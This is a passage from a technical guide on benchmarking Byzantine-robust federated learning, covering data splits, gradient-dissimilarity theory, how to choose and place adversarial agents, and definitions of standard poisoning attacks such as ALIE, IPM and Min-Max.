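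The effective number of classes makes the first three schemes comparable. For ten equally common classes, it is 1/(0.1 + 0.9(1 − γ)²) under γ-similarity with ten honest agents, and 1/(b² + (1 − b)²/9) under the Fang split. Each row of the table lists settings that give the same effective number.

| Effective classes per agent | Dirichlet α | Similarity γ | Fang bias b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
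| 3.1 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| 5.5 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| 9.2 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.19 |

### Which artificial split resembles real data

Khan and colleagues compared Dirichlet and Fang splits of CIFAR-10 among 100 agents with data sets that come divided by user. They looked at three properties:

- **Amount of data.** Under the Dirichlet split, the number of examples per agent varied widely, as it does in the real data sets. Under the Fang split, nearly every agent had about 500.
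- **Number of classes.** Dirichlet agents had widely varying numbers of classes. Fang agents had all ten, except at b = 0.9.
- **Clusters.** Khan and colleagues plotted each agent's class counts as a point. Above b = 0.2, the Fang agents formed tight clusters, because agents in one group have the same mix of classes. The Dirichlet agents did not cluster in this way.

They concluded that the Dirichlet split is more realistic. That is reasonable for data sets of individual users, such as FEMNIST, but may not hold elsewhere. For instance, hospitals with the same specialty could well form clusters.

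The split also affected how much damage an attack did. Khan and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean, under the same sign-opposing attack they used to compare data sets. The table lists their results by effective number of classes, calculated from the formulas above.

| Split | Effective classes | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang, b = 0.1 | 10 | 89% | 84% |
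| Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 4.0 | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet, α = 0.1 | 1.8 | 86% | 59% |
| Fang, b = 0.9 | 1.2 | 84% | 75% |

Without an attack, accuracy falls steadily as each agent's data covers fewer classes. Under attack, a less concentrated split does the most damage. Khan and colleagues explain that honest updates are more scattered under the Dirichlet split, which makes a malicious update easier to hide. Under the Fang split, 100 agents fall into ten groups, so each agent has about nine others with the same mix of classes and similar updates. The Dirichlet agents also differ in how much data they have, which could explain part of the gap. A single figure for label concentration does not fully describe a split, and a benchmark should not switch between schemes partway through a sweep.

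### Natural splits

In a natural split, each agent is one user (as in FEMNIST), hospital or device. The designer still has to decide which agents to drop for having too little data, how many of the rest to sample, and whether to hold out test data for each agent.

Natural splits contain differences that the artificial schemes leave out. The Dirichlet, similarity, Fang and shard splits vary only how often each label appears, so an agent with many sevens has the same range of handwriting as every other agent. Real writers also form their sevens differently. Hospitals can differ in their patients, scanners and labelling habits, but a network of hospitals may have only a handful of members, which leaves little room for varying the number of attackers.

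The designer can also create milder versions of a natural split. Pooling all the examples and redistributing them at random, with each agent getting as many as it had before, produces an IID control. Pooling only some of them produces intermediate cases. If a defence does much better on the control, differences in the content of the agents' data are hurting it. If it does equally badly on both, the cause must be something else, such as unequal amounts of data or the difficulty of the task.

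### Gradient dissimilarity

Labels affect a robust rule only through the updates they produce, so theory describes heterogeneity in terms of gradients. Allouah and colleagues use a bound with two constants in *Robust Distributed Learning*. The honest agents satisfy (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every model θ,

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇L_H(θ)‖², with the sum over i in H.

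The left side is the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean. At the minimum of the honest loss, the mean gradient is zero and only G² remains on the right. G therefore limits how much the honest gradients still differ when training has succeeded, and B limits how fast the differences grow away from the minimum.

In the mean-estimation problem of the previous section, agent i's gradient is θ − aᵢ. The distances between gradients do not depend on θ, so B can be 0, and G² is the variance of the honest vectors. In the four-agent example, G² is 18.

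Most earlier theory on Byzantine robustness used G alone, which rules out even simple regression problems. Allouah and colleagues give an example with two honest agents whose gradients are θ and 0. The mean gradient is θ/2, and the average squared distance from it is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once θ is large enough. But this distance always equals the squared mean gradient, so G = 0 and B = 1 describe the problem exactly.

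### The breakdown point and the unavoidable error

Allouah and colleagues prove a limit for every algorithm, whatever aggregation rule it uses. Suppose that the honest loss is smooth and has curvature of at least μ everywhere, and that the algorithm must cope with every such problem that satisfies (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity with G > 0. It can be (f, ε)-resilient only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ε ≥ (1/(8μ)) · G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

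The first condition gives the breakdown point, which is the usual one half when B = 0 and falls as B grows. The second gives an error that no algorithm can guarantee to avoid, even below the breakdown point.

The proof compares two situations that the server cannot tell apart. One group of f agents behaves as if its best model were z, another group of f behaves as if its best model were 0, and the remaining n − 2f agents also have their minimum at 0. Either group of f could be the Byzantine one. The honest optimum is 0 if the agents at z are Byzantine, but it moves towards z if they are honest. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so it has to output the same model.

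For B = 0, let all the losses have the same curvature μ. If the agents at z are honest, they make up a share q = f/(n − f) of the honest agents, and the honest optimum is qz. The variance of the honest gradients is μ²‖z‖²q(1 − q). Setting it equal to G² gives the squared distance between the two possible optima:

q²‖z‖² = (G²/μ²) · f/(n − 2f).

Any output from the server is at least half that distance from one of the optima. The excess loss relative to that optimum is at least μ/8 times the square of the full distance, which is the bound in the theorem.

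B lowers the breakdown point because it can allow the losses of the n − 2f remaining honest agents to be completely flat, so that their gradients are always zero. The outcome then depends only on f agents that pull towards z and f that pull towards 0. If the agents at z are honest, the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their mean is exactly (n − 2f)/f times the squared mean. The definition permits this when B² ≥ (n − 2f)/f, which is equivalent to f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²). Since z can then be arbitrarily far away, the error is unbounded.

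For 20 agents, the theorem gives the following values of f/(n − (2 + B²)f), the factor by which G²/(8μ) has to be multiplied.

| | B² = 0 | B² = 1 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown point | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Largest f below it | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Factor at f = 2 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Factor at f = 4 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Factor at f = 6 | 0.75 | 3.00 | no guarantee |
| Factor at f = 9 | 4.50 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

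With two attackers, B has little effect on the unavoidable error. With four, raising B² from 0 to 2 triples that error, and adding a fifth attacker at B² = 2 removes the guarantee.

The bound applies to the worst problem in a class, so the error in a single run can fall below it. In the worked example, n = 4, f = 1, G² = 18 and μ = 1, so the lower bound on the worst-case error is 1.125. Krum still recovered the honest mean exactly against the first attacker, though it could not do so on every problem with the same G. Against the second attacker, its excess loss was 13.5.

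Allouah and colleagues also prove that robust gradient descent has a final error at most four times the lower bound if its aggregation rule has the smallest conceivable robustness coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f). They know of no rule with that coefficient. Nearest-neighbour mixing gets within a constant factor of it, so the error is still of the same order as the lower bound, but training breaks down at a smaller fraction of Byzantine agents.

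In their experiment on MNIST, training failed with well under half of the agents Byzantine. Ten honest agents held one digit each and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, while one to nine Byzantine agents flipped the signs of their updates. The trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median, all with nearest-neighbour mixing as a pre-aggregation step, failed once more than a quarter of the agents were Byzantine. A quarter is the breakdown point for B² = 2, but the experiment does not show that B² was 2. Another rule or pre-aggregation step might also have tolerated a larger Byzantine fraction.

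### Sweeping heterogeneity

Since the tolerable number of attackers depends on heterogeneity, a benchmark should vary the two together. A result at one value of α shows only one point of that relationship, and the best defence at that value may not be the best at others. The library of González and colleagues plots results as a heatmap, with γ on one axis and the number of Byzantine agents on the other. Their example keeps the number of honest agents at ten as attackers are added.

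Spacing the levels by effective number of classes works better than spacing them by α. Raising α from 10 to 100 increases the effective number only from 9.2 to 9.9, so including both levels would add little. An IID split and α values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 cover the range more evenly. Attack strengths need retuning at each level, because when honest updates vary more, malicious updates can deviate further without standing out.

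The designer should also divide the data among the honest agents only, as the library of González and colleagues does. Khan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 agents and then made 20 of them Byzantine, which takes about a fifth of the data out of honest training. If the split is very uneven, those 20 may hold most of the examples of some class, and accuracy on that class would then fall even if the attackers sent nothing. The designer should test every defence on the same split and repeat the experiment on several splits, because one random draw can be unusually easy or hard.

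### Reporting measured dissimilarity

The values of α and γ describe the labels, while the bounds depend on the gradients, which also change with the model and the stage of training. A benchmark should therefore report measured dissimilarity beside the split parameter. Finding G and B exactly would mean checking every possible model, so Allouah and colleagues use an approximation:

1. Train without Byzantine agents to get a model close to the honest optimum.
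2. Pick a second model very far from it and place 101 evenly spaced models on the line between them, endpoints included.
3. At each of these models, compute the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean, and the squared length of the mean.
4. Try 100 values of B² between 0 and (n − 2f)/f. For each, find the smallest G² that satisfies the definition at all 101 models.
5. Keep the pair that gives the smallest value of G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f).

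The result is a rough guide, because the 101 models lie on one line and dissimilarity may be higher elsewhere. It also cannot show that a benchmark has passed its breakdown point, because the search allows only values of B² up to the limit for the given number of attackers, f. Any dissimilarity that B does not cover goes into G, so the same data set can have a different G and B for each f.

Measuring the two quantities from step 3 at regular intervals during an attack-free run gives a more direct record. The honest agents should compute them on all their data, since small batches add sampling noise unrelated to heterogeneity. The last measurement, close to the optimum, gives a lower estimate of G². Readers can then see whether a smaller α made the gradients more different on that task.

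### Interpreting a drop on uneven data

A defence may match attack-free training on IID data but fall ten points short on uneven data because it discards honest updates, rather than because it is faulty. Krum and the medians discarded honest updates in experiments by Karimireddy and colleagues. Running the same defence on the same split without attackers shows how much accuracy it loses this way.

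Training may also have stopped too soon. In the convergence bound of Allouah and colleagues, heterogeneity slows progress by a factor of 1 − κB². With 20 agents, 4 of them Byzantine, B² = 2 and the smallest possible κ of 1/3, the bound requires three times as many rounds as with B = 0. They also saw a slowdown in their regression experiment, but they leave open whether it is unavoidable for every algorithm. The number of rounds should therefore be large enough for the most uneven split in the sweep, with the attackers present.

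Some of the remaining gap may be error that no algorithm can guarantee avoiding. The theorem doesn't show how much, because its bound covers a whole class of problems and the measured G and B are approximate. In a regression experiment with 20 honest agents, the upper bound of Allouah and colleagues exceeded the loss before training, and so was useless, once more than a quarter of all agents were Byzantine. The gap is evidence against a defence if another one does better on the same split under equally well-tuned attacks. If every defence in the benchmark stops at about the same level, the data may be what limits them.

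## Setting the number, identity and weight of adversarial agents

"Twenty percent Byzantine" can describe two different experiments. The designer can add attackers to a fixed group of honest agents, or start with a group of agents that all hold data and turn a fifth of them into attackers. Converting agents also removes their honest data from training, so accuracy can fall even if the defence works perfectly.

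### Adding attackers or converting honest agents

The sample configuration of González and colleagues adds one to four attackers to ten honest agents, for a Byzantine fraction of 9% to 29%. The honest loss stays the same in every run, so the runs are comparable. The drawbacks are small: the group grows with the number of attackers, and the design can't produce fractions between 17% (two attackers) and 23% (three). Attackers who train on wrong labels also need data, so the designer has to give them copies of the honest agents' examples.

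Khan and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among the agents before making some of them Byzantine. The experiments in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* do the same, since they divide the data among all n agents. Converting an agent this way changes the correct answer, because its data no longer count towards the honest result. Suppose that four agents in a mean-estimation problem hold 0, 0, 0 and 8, so the honest mean is 2. If the agent with 8 turns Byzantine, the honest mean becomes 0. A defence that ignores the attacker completely will correctly output 0, but a designer who compares this with the attack-free result will record an error of 2.

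Converting agent j from honest to adversarial moves the honest mean ā by (ā − aⱼ)/(n − 1). One agent in 100 hardly matters, but one in four moves the mean by a third of that agent's distance from it. If the honest loss weights each agent by its share pⱼ of the data, the factor 1/(n − 1) becomes pⱼ/(1 − pⱼ), which is 1.15 for an agent with 53.4% of the data. Test accuracy also mixes the effect of losing the agent's data with the effect of the attack, because the test set usually still contains examples like those the agent held. A leave-out control, in which the would-be attacker is absent, separates the two effects.

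Adding attackers is better for comparing rules. Converting honest agents into attackers suits questions about a particular network, such as what happens if an intruder takes over one of four hospitals, because the harm then includes the loss of that hospital's data.

### Which agents attack

Which agents attack makes little difference if all agents hold equal amounts of IID data, but in real networks it can matter more than the choice of defence. Malkani examined this in three medical data sets from FLamby, a benchmark collection whose data are already divided by institution.

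| Data set | Task and model | Agents | Largest share of data | Smallest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed-Heart-Disease | Heart disease, logistic regression | 4 hospitals | 40.9% | 6.2% |
| Fed-TCGA-BRCA | Breast cancer survival, linear Cox model | 6 regions | 28.6% | 4.6% |
| Fed-ISIC2019 | Skin lesions, linear layer on a frozen image network | 6 centres | 53.4% | 1.9% |

Malkani tested every possible single attacker and pair of attackers, giving 10 combinations for the heart data and 21 for each of the other datasets. Picking attackers at random would have mixed the differences between hospitals with the variation across seeds. On the skin images, a single attacker lowered the robust rules' scores by 2.2 to 5.5 points, averaged over all six centres. When the largest centre attacked, even the rules that ignore data size lost 10.9 to 13.3 points, though much of that drop came from losing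 the centre's data.

The audit is a single-author preprint. It uses only linear models, so its accuracy figures may not carry over to deep networks. Its findings on which rules are valid and how weights affect them are mostly arithmetic, and they hold for any model.

Enumerating every set of attackers is impractical for larger groups, since there are more than 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 attackers from 100 agents. A designer can instead draw several random sets and add the worst case by data size, in which the f agents with the most data attack. For example, after a Dirichlet split by class with α = 0.1, the amounts of data per agent roughly follow an exponential distribution. The 20 largest of 100 agents then hold about half of all the data, while 20 random ones hold about 20%, give or take 4 points.

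### How many agents each rule needs

A group of four agents with one attacker is too small for either the original Krum, which requires n ≥ 2f + 3, or Bulyan, which requires n ≥ 4f + 3. If Krum is used anyway, it scores each update by its distance to a single nearest neighbour. An attacker who sends nearly the same update as an honest agent forms the closest pair with it. Krum then selects one of those two updates, so the attacker controls which honest agent's update determines the result.

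Bulyan averages n − 4f values for each parameter, so it has none to average when n ≤ 4f. The trimmed mean needs only n > 2f, but it equals the median when n − 2f is 1 or 2, because only the middle one or two values remain after trimming.

The table follows Malkani's classification of the unweighted rules. "Invalid" means that a rule fails its condition on the number of agents.

| Rule | n = 4, f = 1 | n = 4, f = 2 | n = 6, f = 1 | n = 6, f = 2 |
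|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | valid | invalid | valid | valid |
| Trimmed mean | same as median | invalid | valid | same as median |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | invalid | invalid | valid | invalid |
| Bulyan | invalid | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| Geometric median, centered clipping | valid | invalid | valid | valid |

For four agents and one attacker, a list of seven robust rules therefore shrinks to three: the median, the geometric median and centered clipping. Including the trimmed mean in a results table as well would count the median twice. Malkani confirmed that the two gave identical results in all 500 runs he compared. He marked 30,130 of the 84,344 configurations in the audit as invalid and did not train them.

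These verdicts depend on the version of each rule. The modified Multi-Krum described earlier tolerates any f below n/2, so it would be valid with four agents and one attacker. With 20 agents, Bulyan's guarantee holds up to f = 4, the original Krum's up to f = 8 and the median's up to f = 9. A heatmap that runs up to f = 9 should mark the cells beyond each rule's limit, because a low score there is not evidence that the rule fails within its limit.

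### Weighting agents by the size of their data

Servers often weight agents by how much data they hold. On the skin images without attackers, this raised the balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on each class) of plain averaging from 49.6% to 54.8%. In a robust rule, however, weights also change which agents can control the result.

A weighted median sorts the proposed values for a parameter, adds up the weights from the lowest value, and stops where the total reaches one half. If one agent has more than half of the weight, the total always reaches one half at that agent's value. The largest centre in the skin data has 53.4% of the weight, so the weighted median copied its update for every parameter and the other five centres had no effect. Malkani calls this a dictatorship. It happens without any attack, and the usual check on the number of agents misses it because six agents with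 one attacker satisfy the median's condition.

The weighted geometric median has the same weakness. It always equals the largest centre's update, because moving a distance d away from that update adds 0.534d to the weighted sum of distances that the rule minimises, while reducing the other five centres' terms by at most 0.466d in total. Weighted centered clipping uses every centre's update in a clean run, but if the largest centre attacks, that centre can contribute up to 0.534τ, against at most 0.466τ from the other five combined.

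When the largest centre did attack, these three weighted rules lost 31.8 to 36.5 points. Under every attack except A Little Is Enough, the weighted median ended at 11.7% to 12.6%, close to random guessing. The weighted trimmed mean and Multi-Krum did much better, because they discard updates by count and apply the weights only to the rest.

Before training, a designer can check whether f agents could hold a majority of the weight by adding up the f largest weights. If the sum exceeds one half, the median, geometric median and centered clipping should not use those weights. In the breast cancer data, the two largest regions together hold 47.5%, just under the limit. Malkani found that the weighted geometric median still failed there when the software stopped after ten iterations, although the exact solution would not have failed. The designer should repeat the check whenever the group of agents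 changes. In the heart data, no hospital holds a majority, but Hungary would hold 59.9% of the weight without Cleveland.

All of this assumes that agents report their data sizes truthfully. The smallest hospital in the heart data has 30 training patients and the other three have 456 in total, so it would need to claim only 457 to outweigh them and become the dictator. A benchmark with weighted rules should either state that the server verifies the sizes or let the attackers lie about them.

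### Assumed f and true f

In a real deployment, the number of adversarial agents, f, is unknown to the server, but many benchmarks give the true value to the aggregation rules that need it. The sample configuration of González and colleagues has one list of values for f and no separate entry for the value a rule assumes.

Assuming too few adversarial agents can let attackers shift the result without limit. Suppose 2 of 11 agents each send a huge number M, and the trimmed mean assumes only one adversary (f = 1). It drops one M and keeps the other, which adds M/9 to the average. Overestimating the number is safer but wastes data. With f = 5, the trimmed mean becomes the median and uses only one of the 11 values for each parameter.

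*Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* analyses how the assumed number of adversarial agents, f, affects a new aggregation rule. The rule repeatedly averages the updates within a radius τ of its current estimate and ignores the rest. The square of τ is proportional to (n − f)/f, where n is the total number of agents, so a higher assumed f makes the rule ignore more updates. With 20 agents, raising the assumed f from 2 to 9 shrinks the radius by a factor of 2.7 if the estimated spread stays the same. The paper proves that the rule remains robust if the assumed f is at least the true number and below n/2, but the error bound grows with the assumed f. If the assumed f is too low, the rule may diverge.

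The paper recommends assuming the largest number of adversarial agents, f, that the aggregation rule can tolerate. In its experiments, this hardly affected the new rule, but the trimmed mean and Krum did poorly under some attacks. The experiments test only the true f and the maximum, so they do not show how quickly each rule fails when the assumed f is too low.

A benchmark should vary the true f and the assumed f separately, and include a true f of zero. In Malkani's runs on the skin images with no attacker and an assumed f of 1, plain averaging reached 49.6% accuracy, the unweighted trimmed mean 46.5%, and Krum 23.2%, less than half the accuracy of plain averaging.

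### Results with a hostile majority

The limit of one half, explained earlier, applies to a server that sees only the agents' updates. If ten agents hold correctly labelled digits and ten others hold the same digits with every label raised by one, such a server cannot tell which half is honest.

Das and Sen (2026), in *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, nevertheless report high accuracy with up to 90% of the agents attacking. In their method, FedAOT, the server gives each agent a weight, starting from equal weights, and adjusts it every round:

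1. Average the agents' models with the current weights.
2. Measure the loss of the result on a small validation set held by the server.
3. Lower the weights of agents whose models raise that loss, and raise the others.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.

The attackers raised every label by one, as in the example, with 9 becoming 0. On MNIST, accuracy was 98.78% with 20% attackers and 97.77% with 90%. With 70% attackers, accuracy fell below 2% for plain averaging, the geometric median and FoolsGold, a defence that looks for suspiciously similar updates. Guessing would score 10%, so these lower scores suggest that the models had learned the attackers' labels, as expected when most of the data carry them.

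The validation set lets the server tell the honest half of the agents from the adversarial half, but only if its labels are right and its examples resemble the honest agents' data. None of the three competing methods had access to such a set, so the comparison mixes the benefit of the method with the benefit of the extra data. Adding a model trained on the validation set alone and a competitor such as FLTrust, which also uses trusted data at the server, would separate the two. Das and Sen list constructing the validation set and testing on very uneven data as open problems.

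Label flipping is also a mild test of this design. Each round's average uses the previous round's weights, so an attacker could behave well, earn a high weight and then send an enormous vector. A paper that claims robustness to a majority of attackers should state where the server's data come from, how many examples the server has, and whether the attackers could adapt to the weights.

### Drawing a few agents per round

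In large networks, the server contacts only some of the agents in each round. In the example configuration of González and colleagues it contacts 60% of them, while in a network of phones it may contact a tiny fraction. The number of attackers among the contacted agents then varies from round to round, and some rounds can lack an honest majority even when most agents in the network are honest.

Suppose that 20 of 100 agents are Byzantine and the server draws 10 at random. The probability of drawing exactly x attackers is

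P(x) = C(20, x) · C(80, 10 − x) / C(100, 10),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average is two attackers. For five, the formula gives 15,504 × 24,040,016 / 17,310,309,456,440, or 2.15%. Six attackers have a probability of 0.35%, and seven or more add 0.04%. At least half of the draw is therefore hostile in about 2.5% of rounds, or about 5 rounds in 200. The chance of getting through 200 rounds without such a draw is only about 0.6%.

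The problem is worse for rules that tolerate fewer attackers. The table shows how often a draw of ten contains more attackers than the rule tolerates.

| Assumed f in each draw | Share of rounds with more attackers | Expected number in 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the most that Bulyan allows | 64% | 127 |
| 2, the average number drawn | 32% | 64 |
| 3, the most that the original Krum allows | 11% | 22 |
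| 4, the most that the trimmed mean allows | 2.5% | 5 |

Drawing 20 agents per round instead of 10 greatly reduces the risk that at least half are hostile, to 0.065% of rounds. Fixing the number of attackers in every draw removes these rounds, so the benchmark omits a real risk. It is better to draw at random, use the same draws for every defence, and record the number of attackers in each round, so that the designer can match sudden drops in accuracy with draws that contained many attackers.

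In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) found that the number of agents drawn had no effect on robustness. But they simulated networks of at least 1,000 agents with at most 1% of them Byzantine, where a draw of 25 or 50 agents practically never has a Byzantine majority.

### How many attackers are realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most benchmarks assume too many Byzantine agents. Earlier work on untargeted attacks assumed 20% to 50%. For networks of phones and similar devices, they consider at most 0.1% of agents realistic if the attacker only corrupts data, and at most 0.01% if the attacker controls the updates, which requires breaking into the device.

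They argue that compromising a large share of devices would be too expensive to be worthwhile. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. They put the price of a physical device at about $25. At that price, 0.01% of the phones would cost $2.5 million and 20% would cost $5 billion, not counting the engineers needed to keep the malicious code working. Someone with that much access could earn more by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker could reach a high fraction for less money, but would probably control the server too, and no aggregation rule protects against a malicious server.

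Shejwalkar and colleagues also found that such small numbers of attackers did limited damage. With plain averaging on FEMNIST, corrupted data from 0.1% of agents lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, and manipulated updates from 0.01% lowered it to 73.4%. Simple defences, such as clipping long updates, kept the loss below one point in most settings, even when 1% of agents were adversarial. They conclude that plain averaging is already "highly robust" in practice. This is hard to reconcile with a ten-point loss caused by 0.01% of agents, particularly since they elsewhere call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service. The results support using simple defences more than they support using none.

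The estimates also leave out fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator already prevents them, and argue that an operator who cannot should fix that first. If an attacker can register agents without owning devices, the price per agent falls sharply and the 0.01% limit no longer holds.

Khan and colleagues largely accept the argument about cost. In their StackOverflow network, 20% would mean about 60,000 compromised users. Only 24% of the defence papers they surveyed tested networks of this kind. As mentioned earlier, plain averaging was unharmed in that network below a threshold of 5%, but this figure is uncertain because another passage of their paper gives 2%. They do not reject small-scale tests, and they kept 20% as their default to make their results comparable with earlier ones.

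High adversarial fractions are easiest to justify in small networks, where each agent is a large share of the total. In a group of four hospitals, the lowest fraction above zero is 25%. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider deliberate attacks unlikely there, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. But a scanner can be miscalibrated without an attacker, and contracts do not prevent that. Malkani's choice of one or two attackers among four to six hospitals is reasonable for such faults. Faults can also affect many agents at once if they all install the same broken update, so the price of compromising devices one by one does not limit how many fail.

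The fraction of adversarial agents should depend on the claim the benchmark is meant to support. A claim about phones needs thousands of agents, with attackers drawn at random and making up 1% or less of the total. Simulating a fraction of 0.01% takes at least 10,000 agents, because with fewer it amounts to less than one attacker. A claim about hospitals needs tests with one or two attackers, covering every possible choice of which hospitals they are. Comparing aggregation rules takes higher fractions, up to the point where the rules begin to fail, because at 1% most of them degrade so little that the benchmark cannot rank them.

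## Choosing and tuning the attacks

A defence's score under attack also depends on how well the benchmark designer set up the attack. About 40% of the 50 papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed used simple attacks, such as random noise, flipped signs or flipped labels. Khan and colleagues recommend using both strong published attacks and attacks tailored to the defence under test. In their runs on Fashion-MNIST (trimmed mean, Dirichlet α = 0.1), accuracy was 59% under the sign-opposing attack from the earlier sections and 51% under an attack that fits its direction and strength to the honest updates in every round.

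### What the attacker knows

Gaussian noise, sign flipping and label flipping need only what an agent already has. Inner product manipulation (IPM), A Little Is Enough (ALIE), mimic, Min-Max and Min-Sum also need the honest agents' updates from the current round.

Other attacks also use the defence. The Krum version of the Fang attack builds a model that moves against the direction of training, tests it on a private copy of Krum, and adjusts the size of the move until Krum selects the model. The attack that Khan and colleagues tailored to FLDetector computes the same prediction as the detector, then adds a perturbation whose length equals the average gap between predicted and actual updates.

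Real attackers can rarely read other agents' updates, but they can estimate the mean and spread of those updates by computing honest updates on their own data. A single attacker has only one such update, so it cannot estimate the spread. An ALIE run with one attacker (f = 1) therefore assumes that the attacker can read other agents' updates. Benchmark designers should report which updates their attackers use.

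### Eight standard attacks

In the table, x̄ is the mean of the honest updates and σ is the vector of their per-parameter standard deviations. The definitions mostly follow Zhang and colleagues.

| Attack | What each Byzantine agent sends | Weakness it probes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | A random vector with mean 0 and standard deviation s in each entry | No limit on large updates |
| Sign flipping | −λ times its own honest update | A minority can cancel or reverse the majority |
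| Label flipping | An ordinary update computed on wrong labels | Accepting plausible updates from bad data |
| IPM | −ε x̄ | Limiting the size of the error but not its direction |
| ALIE | x̄ − zσ | Tolerating small errors that add up over rounds |
| Mimic | A copy of one fixed honest agent's update | Favouring whichever updates are most alike |
| Min-Max | x̄ + γp, with the largest γ that keeps its distance to every honest update within the largest distance between two honest updates | Filtering by largest distance |
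| Min-Sum | x̄ + γp, with the largest γ that keeps its summed squared distance to the honest updates within the highest such sum for an honest update | Filtering by total distance |

The direction p in the last two attacks can be −x̄ divided by its length, the negated signs of x̄, or −σ.

Papers can use the same name for different attacks. Zhang and colleagues describe IPM with a mean, but their printed formula has a sum, which makes the same ε 38 times as strong when there are 38 honest agents. Their printed condition for Min-Sum also adds the distances between all pairs of honest updates, which would permit a far larger γ than their description does. Label flipping can mean assigning a random label, assigning one fixed target label, or using Malkani's inverse rule, which changes label y to C − 1 − y when there are C classes.

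Several of the attacks differ only in strength. Min-Max with p = −σ sends x̄ − γσ, which is ALIE with a different way of choosing z. When p points opposite to x̄, Min-Max sends a vector on the same line as IPM's. The sign flipping in the first section's worked example, where the attacker negates the honest mean, is IPM with ε = 1.

Software can calculate γ for the Min-Sum condition without a search. Let S be the sum of the squared distances of the h honest updates from their mean. For any point at distance r from that mean, the sum of squared distances to the honest updates is S + hr². The attacker can therefore move at most as far from the honest mean as the farthest honest update. This limit grows as the data become more uneven.

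### When ALIE sends the honest mean

ALIE is meant to shift the aggregate while its updates stay within the honest spread. The published formula sets its strength z by

Φ(z) = (n − ⌊n/2 + 1⌋)/(n − f),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The attackers look for enough honest agents with more extreme values than their own to form a majority with them.

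With n = 50 and f = 12, a majority is 26 agents. The 12 attackers need 14 honest agents beyond their value, which leaves 24 of the 38 honest agents on the other side. Since 24/38 = 0.632, z is about 0.34. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the median then lands on the attackers' value, 0.34 standard deviations from the honest mean. The plain average moves by only 12/50 of that, or 0.08 standard deviations, so ALIE shifts the median about four times as far. Even a shift of 0.08 can matter, because it has the same sign in every round while sampling noise partly cancels. Karimireddy and colleagues describe both ALIE and IPM as attacks whose small, consistent bias builds up over time.

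With n = 6 and f = 1, a majority is four agents, so the attacker needs three of the five honest agents to have values beyond its own. The ratio is therefore 2/5. A normal distribution has 40% of its values below −0.25, so z is about −0.25, but a maximum deviation can't be negative. Malkani reports z = 0 both here and for four agents with one attacker, which is what software would return if it replaced negative values with zero. With z = 0, the attacker just sends the mean, which doesn't test the defense.

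Malkani flagged these runs, left them out of his average over real attacks, and added a version with z fixed at 1. His software also computes the ALIE mean from all the updates, including the one the attacker would have sent if honest. An ALIE run therefore restores part of the data that a leave-out control removes. This shifted the comparison between the two by as much as 24.9 points, so he excluded ALIE from that analysis.

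The problem also occurs in large groups, because the formula gives a positive z only if f is at least 3 for an even n, or at least 2 for an odd n, regardless of the group's size. With two attackers among 100 agents, z = 0. For the sample configuration of González and colleagues, which has ten honest agents, the formula would give zero for one or two attackers and 0.25 for three or four. Their library avoids this by making the attack strength a separate setting. Any benchmark that uses the formula should report z beside each result.

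### Checking that an attack can do harm

A high score under an attack is evidence for a defence only if the attack lowers accuracy under some reference rule. The designer can test this by comparing plain averaging with and without the attackers. If accuracy does not fall by clearly more than the spread across seeds, the next step is to repeat the comparison with other reference rules, such as Krum and the median.

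Karimireddy and colleagues tested Mimic, a copying attack, on uneven data. It barely affected plain averaging but severely degraded Krum. A benchmark that selected attacks only by their effect on plain averaging would have left Mimic out.

IPM can behave the same way. Under plain averaging, the aggregate is (n − f − εf)/n times the honest mean, so it reverses direction only if ε exceeds (n − f)/f. Malkani's setting of ε = 0.5 leaves 75% of the honest mean with six agents and one attacker, which slows training without misdirecting it. Robust aggregators can reverse direction even when the plain mean does not. For example, if five honest agents send −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, with a mean of 1, and two attackers each send −0.5, the plain mean of all seven is 0.57, which has the right sign, but the median and Krum both give −0.5. This is 1.5 from the honest mean, closer than four of the five honest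 updates, but it pushes the model the wrong way. Limiting the aggregate's distance from the honest mean does not prevent this when that mean is small compared with the spread of the honest updates, as it is near the end of training.

Gaussian noise fails the check if its standard deviation, s, is too small. With 12 attackers among 50 agents, plain averaging keeps 76% of the honest mean and adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.07s to each parameter. The attack therefore has little effect if s matches the honest standard deviation.

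Label flipping also often does little damage. Zhang and colleagues ran the version with a fixed target label and averaged the results over their defences. The attack lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 91.5% on MNIST and from 71.2% to 70.1% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the model gave the attackers' label to only 9.1% of the poisoned test examples. Averages over defences can't show whether the attack would have ruined plain averaging, but the average loss was small, so a good defence would have little damage to prevent.

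### Fixed and optimised strengths

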